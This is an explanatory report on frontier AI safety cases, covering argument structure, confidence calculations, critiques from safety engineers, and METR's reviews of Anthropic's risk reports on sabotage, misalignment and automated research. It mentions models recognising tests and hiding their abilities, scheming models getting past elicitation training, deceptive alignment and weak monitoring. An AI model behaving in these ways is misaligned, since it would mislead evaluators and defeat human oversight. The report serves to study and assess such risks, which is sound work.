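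| Sub-claims | Divide the top-level claim into statements that people can check | 1. The model scores below apprentice level at finding flaws. 2. It scores below apprentice level at exploiting them. 3. The tests resemble real attacks. 4. The testers got the model's best performance |
| Argument | Explains why the sub-claims support the top-level claim | If the model falls short at its best, on tests that resemble real attacks, it will fall short in real attacks too |
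| Evidence | Supports the sub-claims | Scores of 12% and 8%, compared with 30% for apprentices who took the same tests; test records that outsiders have reviewed |
| Defeater | Gives a reason to doubt a step | The testers gave the model too little computing power |

The tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to mark, because the model either finds the string or does not.

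The full template by Goemans and colleagues also separates known kinds of cyberattack from new ones, because nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of. For new kinds, the developer relies on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. A complete safety case would need similar branches for dangers other than cyberattacks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and a reason to believe that the combined remaining risk is acceptable.

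An inability argument is the claim that a model could not do a given harm even without safeguards. The developers of the most capable models can no longer honestly make this argument for cyberattacks, now that Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They can argue instead that their safeguards would stop the model (a control argument), or that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm (a trustworthiness argument). Both are harder to support than an inability argument, which can be based on low test scores.

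### Attacking one step

Suppose a reviewer notices that the testers gave the model one hour per task, although a real attacker could give it ten. The scores may be accurate, but they don't show what the model can do at its best, so sub-claim 4 is in doubt.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) would call this an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence itself, for example by showing that the marking program had a bug. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that a claim is false, such as a non-expert using the model to break into a replica of a power company's network.

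Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues use, one unresolved defeater leaves the top-level claim unsupported, however good the other steps are, though the claim may still be true. The testers can repeat the exercises with ten hours per task. If the model's score for finding flaws rises only from 12% to 13%, they have refuted the defeater. If it rises to 35%, it exceeds the apprentices' 30%, and the developer has to weaken the model, withhold it, or add safeguards and argue for control instead.

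Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters to their own template. For example, commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and governments may hold private collections of software flaws that would make the model more capable. Another is that a company may not follow its emergency procedure, because it has strong incentives not to withdraw a product that earns it money.

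### Four meanings of quality

Someone who calls a safety case good may mean that its argument is valid, that its evidence is strong, that the developer has answered the objections, or that its conclusion is true. A case can do well on one and badly on another, as four invented examples show:

| Case | Valid argument? | Strong evidence? | Objections answered? | True conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
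| A developer reasons perfectly from scores that a faulty program recorded | Yes | No | No | No |
| A developer tests a model thoroughly in English and concludes that it is safe in every language | No | Yes | No | No |
| A developer answers every objection, but the model recognised the tests and hid its abilities | Yes | Apparently | Yes | No |
| A developer says that a small, harmless model is safe because its engineers are careful | No | No | No | Yes |

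An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Reviewers can check this without knowing much about the model, but some mistakes are easy to miss. Barrett and colleagues warn that "uplift" may mean something more demanding in the top-level claim than in the tests that support it. They also warn of circular arguments, such as one that relies on a test whose designers assumed that AI lacks the ability being tested.

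Strong evidence is hard to recognise because high confidence may come mostly from what people believed beforehand. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model is too weak to help attackers, and the model then fails a hacking test. A weak model would always fail, but a capable one would also fail half the time because the testers did not give it the right tools. Failure is therefore twice as likely for a weak model as for a capable one (a likelihood ratio of 2), so the developer's confidence should rise only to about 95%. If better tools cut a capable model's failure rate to 2%, the ratio is 50 and confidence should rise to 99.8%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends checking the evidence with such ratios before calculating confidence in a claim.

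A safety case may have no open defeaters (unanswered objections) because it is excellent, or because its reviewers had only two days and no access to the model. How much the lack of open defeaters tells us therefore depends on who looked for them, and on how much time and access they had.

A reader with enough access and expertise can assess the first three kinds of quality from the documents. The fourth, whether the conclusion is true, depends on the model. Any score for safety case quality would therefore measure the first three, and it would be a useful leading indicator of risk only if safety cases that do well on those three also tend to have true conclusions.

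### Putting a number on confidence

A developer who says "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" hasn't said how confident it is in that claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to parts of the cyber template.

Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The developer first builds the positive case, with valid steps and evidence strong enough to treat as true. Challengers then search for defeaters, and the developer resolves them. Finally, someone lists the remaining doubts and decides whether they are small enough to accept. Barrett and colleagues found this last stage especially awkward for new kinds of cyberattack. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee these attacks, but it has to estimate how much harm they could do before it can accept a remaining doubt about the monitoring.

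Calculating confidence also requires probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the argument. Some of these are forecasts, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline within a day. Barrett and colleagues obtained their forecasts through a Delphi procedure that used language models instead of human experts. They assigned roles such as economist or futurist to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies answered in up to five rounds, and the final average gave more weight to copies that had changed their answers less.

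They first tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. This result is encouraging but limited, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling which events will happen.

The panel then estimated the chance that each of the eight defeaters to the cyber template was justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that a scheming model could get past the extra training that testers use to bring out its abilities. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to deal with most of these problems in a finished case, so the figures apply only to the template.

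Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues see this as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements vary more. But asking 50 copies of one model is more like asking one expert 50 times than asking 50 experts, and the answers can agree and still be wrong. The model's knowledge also ended in October 2023, before most of the evidence appeared that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested.

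### How small doubts add up

If a safety case has ten steps that must all hold, and reviewers are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the whole case depends on how much the steps' failures overlap. If the steps are independent, confidence in the whole is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. At worst, each step fails in a different 5% of possible situations, so at least one fails in 50% of them and confidence drops to 50%. If all ten steps would fail in the same 5% of situations, confidence stays at 95%.

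Barrett and colleagues applied the first two calculations to a fragment of the cyber case. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. They assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for these three steps and included some further doubt about the assumptions that connect them. Confidence in the claim came to about 20% if the steps were independent and zero in the worst case.

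The fragment has seven parts that need a probability. To reach 95% confidence overall, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each, and a full safety case has many more parts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such numbers are hard to justify, though they think trying to produce them improves a safety case. They leave open whether anyone can find a practical way to reach the very high confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

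Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both calculations punish a developer for dividing an argument into more steps, even when the extra detail makes it more convincing. They also treat every sub-claim as a link in a chain, although some sub-claims are separate reasons to believe the same thing. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the formula according to how the sub-claims are related. Their example has three sub-claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

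| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and the doubts may not overlap | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must hold, and each is likelier if the earlier ones do | Multiply the conditional probabilities | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
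| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each is an independent reason to believe the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The new method is more realistic, but its results depend heavily on how the analyst chooses to structure the argument. A company that wanted a better number could present three steps that must all hold as three independent reasons, and its stated doubt would fall from 38.8% to 0.3%.

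It doesn't help with the seven-day shutdown either, because each stage depends on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that multiplying is exactly right, and they get 21.8%.

The method can also be too pessimistic. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing alone gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis of the software gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two are adequate and independent, which leaves 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, which can't be right if the only worry is that the two lines of evidence overlap, because the tests would still justify 95%.

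### Do the numbers mean anything?

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They looked for realistic examples in which each method gave an absurd answer, and found them for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's was unsuitable for the exercise.

One method calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% sure the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, meaning the analyst was almost certain the list had missed something, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

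Another method gave different results depending on how analysts grouped the hazards. Graydon and Holloway gave it 21 hazards, with very poor evidence for one of them, and it still rated the argument acceptable. When they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, it rated the argument unacceptable, although the system had not changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids these results because reviewers first check that the argument is sound. They would reject a case with a hopeless hazard list before anyone calculated anything. This answers the absurd examples well, but it means that the assessment depends mostly on human judgement and the number adds only a little. It also doesn't meet Graydon and Holloway's main demand for evidence that typical analysts get trustworthy answers about real systems.

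They found very little such evidence. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed steps in an argument on a five-point scale, and some assessed the same step twice. A student's two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of step. In a survey about a different method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, but nobody tested this.

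Many safety practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Researchers still propose new ones. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to update confidence while a system is in use. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and illustrates the method with one simple example. Graydon and Holloway had argued ten years earlier that a single plausible example can't show a method is reliable.

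Rough numbers can still help a developer to compare two versions of an argument or find its weakest step. They also show why confidence in the argument matters so much when the potential harm is extreme. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula, in which P is the probability that the argument is correct:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a developer argues that a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and they think the chance is 2% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, or 11 times the developer's figure, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Safeguards that reduced the 0.01% to zero would barely change the total, while raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% would cut it by almost three-quarters.

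### The dispute with safety engineers

AI alignment researchers have mostly written about safety cases for the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues, whose background is in safety assurance, object that this leaves out much of what makes the method work. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because they passed their test flights.

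On this view, an AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has missed its best chances to remove the danger. It could have changed the training data, for example, or rejected a design whose reasoning would be hard to monitor. Feakins and colleagues fear that safety cases made this way will become "paper safety", documents that only confirm what a company has already decided.

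The engineers also criticise details of the alignment research. In the cyber template, the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument for why these would be enough. The criticism is fair, but Barrett and colleagues had supplied much of the missing argument a year earlier by setting time limits for detection, revision and shutdown. Spelling out the steps also made it easier to see how doubtful they were, which supports the engineers' view that the argument matters as much as the evidence.

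Feakins and colleagues offer a safety case for the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It addresses two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, it combines evidence from development, release and later use. For example, a developer can't remove everything about dangerous weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records who has accepted the remaining risk. This safety case covers more of the model's life than the cyber template does, but it is only an illustration, and two dangers are too few to support such a broad claim.

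The alignment researchers had already conceded some of these points. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers also need assurance for earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model at all. They did not think a comprehensive safety case for a frontier model was feasible yet, and they warned that their template did not guarantee safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), another of the papers under criticism, does not claim that its own sketch of a case would be sufficient or sound.

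They could also argue that AI developers can't simply copy aerospace practice. Aircraft designers choose each part and know what it is for, whereas AI developers have to find out what a model can do after training it, so their safety cases must rely more on tests. That is a good reason for AI safety cases to differ from aerospace ones, but also a reason to have less confidence in them.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe may distort their thinking, and would rather have them collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development.

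Anyone who grades safety cases has to take a position in this dispute. If a company writes a detailed and well-tested case in the week before release, an alignment researcher might rate it highly and a safety engineer might rate it poorly.

### Do better cases go with safer systems?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had been the best opportunity to discover the design flaws behind the fire. But the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

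A careful reader could have noticed that the Nimrod's safety case was poor, because it left so many hazards unresolved. This is some evidence that the quality of a safety case can warn of danger. But it is only one accident, and investigators will look harder for faults in the paperwork of an aircraft that has crashed than anyone does in the paperwork of aircraft still flying.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson objected more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather have them look for ways the system could be unsafe. If this confirmation bias is strong, a longer and more persuasive safety case may show only that its writers worked harder to persuade.

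Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased, so they propose appointing challengers, first inside the company and then outside it, to find flaws in the safety case. The challengers would act like a prosecutor arguing against a defence lawyer. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch a missile by accident. One of the people involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison with a court works only if the challengers have enough time and access, which an AI company usually controls.

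Defenders of safety cases also point out that the Nimrod Review did not recommend abolishing them. Haddon-Cave wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on the danger. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that practitioners mostly regard safety cases as effective, but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one standard notation, but that shows only how widely engineers use them.

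Even a sharp fall in accidents in Britain's offshore oil industry would not show how much safety cases had contributed, because other things changed too. Britain required safety cases for offshore installations from 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The inquiry into the disaster also led Britain to give responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies had their own reasons to be more careful.

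Graydon and Holloway suggest a more direct test: collect many old safety cases, assess how much confidence each one justified, and check whether the systems with weaker cases had more accidents. They expect this to be difficult because companies generally keep their safety cases confidential and accidents are rare. If 2% of systems with poor cases had a serious accident, compared with 1% of those with good cases, researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to adjust for regulators who demand the most thorough cases for the most dangerous systems. Otherwise, better safety cases could be associated with more accidents even if they prevented some.

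## Why is it hard to collect comparable data on safety case quality?

To find out whether AI systems with better safety cases are safer, researchers would need a collection of cases that independent reviewers had scored in the same way. No such collection exists for frontier models. Developers publish many safety documents, but few contain a complete argument, and outsiders can rarely see all the evidence.

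### What there is to score

The most common document is the system card, which reports a new model's test results. It contains much of the evidence a safety case would need, but usually no single argument linking that evidence to a top-level claim. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, staff also write safeguards reports, but these go to an internal advisory group, so outsiders mostly see what the company repeats in its system cards. Google DeepMind has published separate reports comparing some of its models with the limits in its own framework.

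The European Union asks for something closer to a safety case. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, the developer of a model that could pose "systemic risks" sends regulators a model report. The report describes the model, includes any outside evaluations, and explains how the developer identified and reduced the risks and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which amounts to listing defeaters in advance. Developers following the code must also give outside evaluators free access to test these models (Fortune, 2026). But the public sees at most a summary of a model report, so only regulators could score the full versions.

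Anthropic's risk reports are the closest public equivalent to a safety case. The company's policy is to publish one every three to six months, covering threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and lists the argument's limitations. The argument is effectively a safety case, and a reviewer can challenge it one step at a time.

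The first such document was a trial run by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR assessed it in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and has since reviewed all or part of three more Anthropic documents. Four of the arguments that METR has assessed show how much they differ:

| Case | Claimed risk of catastrophe | Systems | Threat | Main evidence | Withheld from the public |
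|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Very low, but not negligible | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and similar later models | Sabotage, by nine routes | Capability tests, an alignment audit, behaviour in use, safeguards | Short passages on training and research |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Very low, but not negligible | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | Alignment assessment, security, monitoring | Five passages |
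| Section on automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | AI that automates research in a dangerous field | A survey of 16 staff | Survey questions and other internal data |
| Section on misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Harmful actions by misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Experience with earlier models, training experiments, alignment assessment, monitoring | Passages that include examples relevant to monitoring |

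### A right conclusion from a weak case

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave one of METR's harshest verdicts in their review of the August section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July 2026 models low, but they agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

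Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

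Anthropic's case depends heavily on the disputed part. Anthropic claims that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" (Claim 3), and that if a model did have such misalignment, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6). If Claim 3 is wrong, the main protection left is that the model may not be capable enough to do great harm.

A hypothetical example illustrates why a reviewer can accept the conclusion of a safety case and still reject the case. Suppose that safeguards would fail to stop a misaligned model 40% of the time. Reviewers put the chance of misalignment at 5% if the evidence of alignment is strong, but cannot put it below 20% if the evidence is weak.

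| | Limited model, with a 5% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe | Model that certainly could cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of alignment | 0.1% | 2% |
| Weak evidence of alignment | 0.4% | 8% |

The weak evidence adds only 0.3 percentage points to the risk for the limited model, so a reviewer may still call it low. The same weakness adds six points for the more capable model. Because a score for the conclusion would stay high until the capabilities arrived, reviewers could have noticed the problem earlier by scoring the argument.

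METR separated the two judgements even more clearly in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's models had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have believed the chance was 40%.

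Five of the 16 participants at first chose answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with them but not with the others, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said this. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example if people still chose the direction and AI did the rest.

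METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field.

That second reason works only for models that the public can use. If someone thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that outsiders would have an 80% chance of noticing the ability within months, then a few months without any reports of it should lower the estimate to about 2%. If the model is available only inside the company, and outsiders would have only a 10% chance of hearing about the ability, the estimate falls only to about 9%. Model 2 was available only internally in August, when Anthropic's staff were using it heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details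 unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The written case matters most for such models because outsiders have so little other evidence.

METR's other two reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 were less critical. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found several sub-claims weak, partly because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR was again more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR had far more internal data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

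| Anthropic's case | Did METR accept the conclusion? | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, pilot, 2025 | Yes | Mostly adequate |
| Sabotage, February 2026 | Yes | Several sub-claims weak |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Yes | Evidence inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Yes | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

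A dataset that recorded only whether reviewers accepted the conclusion would contain five identical entries. An indicator that never changes cannot warn anyone.

### Different claims, and few of them

Anthropic's safety cases do not all argue for the same claim, so these verdicts may not mean that the cases are getting worse. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and, as SiliconANGLE reports, attributed the change to the break-ins by its models. It is easier to support a claim that risk is "low" than that it is "very low", so the August case could have scored better than the previous one simply because its claim was weaker.

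The terms for levels of risk are also imprecise. In its review of the pilot, METR calls the risk of sabotage "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. In August, Anthropic used those two terms for two different ratings.

Combining such words is even harder. Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with four sub-claims, two using "unlikely" and two using "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these mean 20% and 35%. If the sub-claims are independent reasons for the same conclusion, multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.5%. If one blind spot could defeat all four, the combined probability could be as high as 20%. Two reviewers who agree on every sub-claim could therefore still disagree about the case.

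Anthropic has also changed what it measures. In February, it assessed automated research by asking whether Opus 4.6 was close to doing all the necessary work itself. The August report uses an updated threshold, which SiliconANGLE quotes as double the pace of progress before AI sped it up. Progress could double while people still do essential parts of the work, so a model could cross the August threshold without crossing the February one. The new threshold addresses one of METR's objections, but scores for the two sections can no longer be compared.

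Even a reviewer with a fixed method must decide which claims to score. In the pilot, METR found the reasoning sufficient for 13 of 16 claims, or 81%. In its updated review of the February section on automated research, it found the reasoning sufficient for two of five, or 40%. But ten of the pilot's claims were closely related claims about the routes to sabotage, and METR found the reasoning sufficient for all ten. Without them, the pilot's share falls to three of six, or 50%, which is close to the later result. METR picked the five February claims itself, and another reviewer might have picked others.

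Five reviews in 13 months are also very few, especially since METR wrote them all and they concern one developer. Nor are they independent, because successive reports reuse arguments and METR drew on what it had learned from earlier reviews.

For a different project covering more companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked the same question about all four over the same month, which avoids the problem of different claims. But METR made the assessment itself, so the report is evidence of the risk at those companies, not of how well each company can argue that its systems are safe.

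### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, since a full account of a model's safeguards could help an attacker and training details could help a competitor. For the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria: what kind of information they covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to any disagreement about the claims. METR found the redactions small and justified, but it considered some of the redacted information essential to its own judgement, including an estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

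The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much readers must take on trust. The February section on automated research had no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that the company had never published, including the survey. By contrast, the sabotage report had five redacted passages, but METR received a version with those passages included.

Unpublished evidence can make a company look better or worse. In October, withheld examples made METR less confident in Anthropic's monitoring. In the spring, unpublished details about how staff used Opus 4.6, and examples of its mistakes, had made METR think the risk from automated research was lower. Scores based only on the public text would have been too high in October and too low in the spring.

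Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report on the company's research speed are the most severe example of this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz explains that METR could disclose only what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable defence of secrecy, but the secrecy also means that a second reviewer could not repeat the assessment.

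### Standards that rise with capability

A safety argument that holds for one model may not hold for the next. In the pilot, one of Anthropic's three main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than "tens of minutes" of independent work. METR accepted this claim, but less than a year later METR estimated the 80% time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours. If Anthropic had made the same claim about that model, a competent reviewer would have rejected it.

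Developers also lose evidence as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence.

A falling score could therefore mean that a company has become careless, or that it is doing careful work on a harder problem. One solution would be to keep a fixed score, which shows whether a case meets the same standards of argument and evidence as last year's, and a relative score, which shows whether it is good enough for the model in question. If the fixed score stays level while the relative score falls, safety work is failing to keep up with capability, which is a more useful warning than either score would give alone.

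Scores can also become outdated when new facts emerge. According to the same blog post, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers and revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. Reviewers who praised those safeguards during the eleven months would have made an honest mistake. A dataset should keep the original score and record the correction separately, because forecasters need to know what a reviewer could have told them at the time.

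### Who publishes, and who chooses the reviewer

Developers choose which safety cases outsiders see, so the visible cases are not a random sample. A company can keep a weak case private or not write one at all. Anthropic publishes more than other developers and invites criticism from METR, but in its policy it promises only to "work towards" regular, public outside review.

The average score of published safety cases can fall just because more companies publish them. Suppose that three companies publish cases that score 7, 6 and 5 out of 10, an average of 6. A new law then requires three others to publish, and each of their cases scores 3. The average falls to 4.5, although no company has become less safe and the public knows more than before. Analysts should therefore follow the same companies over time and report separately how many have published.

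Openness can hurt a company's score in another way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers several embarrassing disclosures in the August report, including that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Each disclosure gives a reviewer a new objection to the safety case, so a company that had the same problem and left it out might score better.

The terms of a review matter too. Anthropic could veto most of METR's reviews of its reports, although METR disclosed this and says it wants later agreements to cover only redactions. METR accepts no payment for its work, but according to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. METR has still published harsh verdicts, which suggests that this has not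 silenced it. But a reviewer who relies on a company's goodwill for the next review has a reason to be cautious, and outsiders cannot tell how many reviews never took place because the two sides could not agree on terms.

Reviews also change the cases they assess. An early version of METR's review of the pilot listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Reviews should lead to fixes like these, but the score then depends on which draft someone reads. For its 2026 reviews of the sabotage report and the February section, METR published two versions and recommends the one that covers the text Anthropic first submitted. That text is a better measure of how well the company argues without help, but readers who want to know which argument it now relies on are better off with the revised text.

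### When reviewers disagree

Safety case scores also depend on who gives them. Chan and Huamani report that METR's team disagreed about some of its findings on Anthropic's research speed. METR publishes a joint verdict, so outsiders cannot calculate how much its reviewers agree.

The rubric is one reason reviewers disagree. METR rates both how clearly a developer presents its evidence and how well the reasoning supports each claim. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, while a "critical" issue makes METR reject it. The score therefore depends on what METR knows from other sources. METR said that, without outside evidence about Opus 4.6, it would probably have called some of the issues in the February section critical. Two reviewers could find the same flaws and give different scores because only one of them had tested the model.

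Inter-rater agreement is the standard check on such scores. Imagine that two reviewers each judge 20 safety cases:

| | Second reviewer: adequate | Second reviewer: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: adequate | 15 | 2 |
| First reviewer: inadequate | 2 | 1 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 cases, or 80%. But each calls 85% of cases adequate, so they would often agree even if they chose at random in those proportions. Both would say "adequate" in 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, of cases and "inadequate" in 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, so the agreement expected by chance is 74.5%.

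Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The inadequate cases matter most for a warning system, and the two reviewers agree on only one of the five cases that either rejected.

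Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers had both accepted eight cases, both rejected eight, and each accepted two that the other rejected, they would still have agreed on 80% of cases, but kappa would have been 0.6. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.73 for the original 20 cases. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of judgements, not just a summary number.

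With so few cases, the estimate is also very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa from about −0.5 to 0.9, which ranges from worse-than-chance to excellent agreement. The two reviewers would have to judge roughly 250 cases to narrow the interval to about 0.2 on either side.

### Possible remedies

A shared template would help when developers make different claims. If every developer had to address the same threat, such as sabotage by a model used inside the company, reviewers could compare the answers directly. Developers should also have to state in the template which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence turned out to be wrong. METR asked for this in its review of the pilot because it could not tell which of several sources Anthropic considered most important. However, companies might fill in a template without thinking,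 a problem Feakins and colleagues warned about and called paper safety. A sensible compromise would be to set a common claim and let each developer choose how to argue for it.

A fixed rubric would make scores more consistent from year to year. METR's rubric is a good start because it separates agreement with the claim from the quality of the reasoning. It would measure the safety case better if reviewers scored how well the developer's own evidence supports the claim before considering outside evidence. The February section would then get a poor score for its argument and, independently, a good one for its conclusion.

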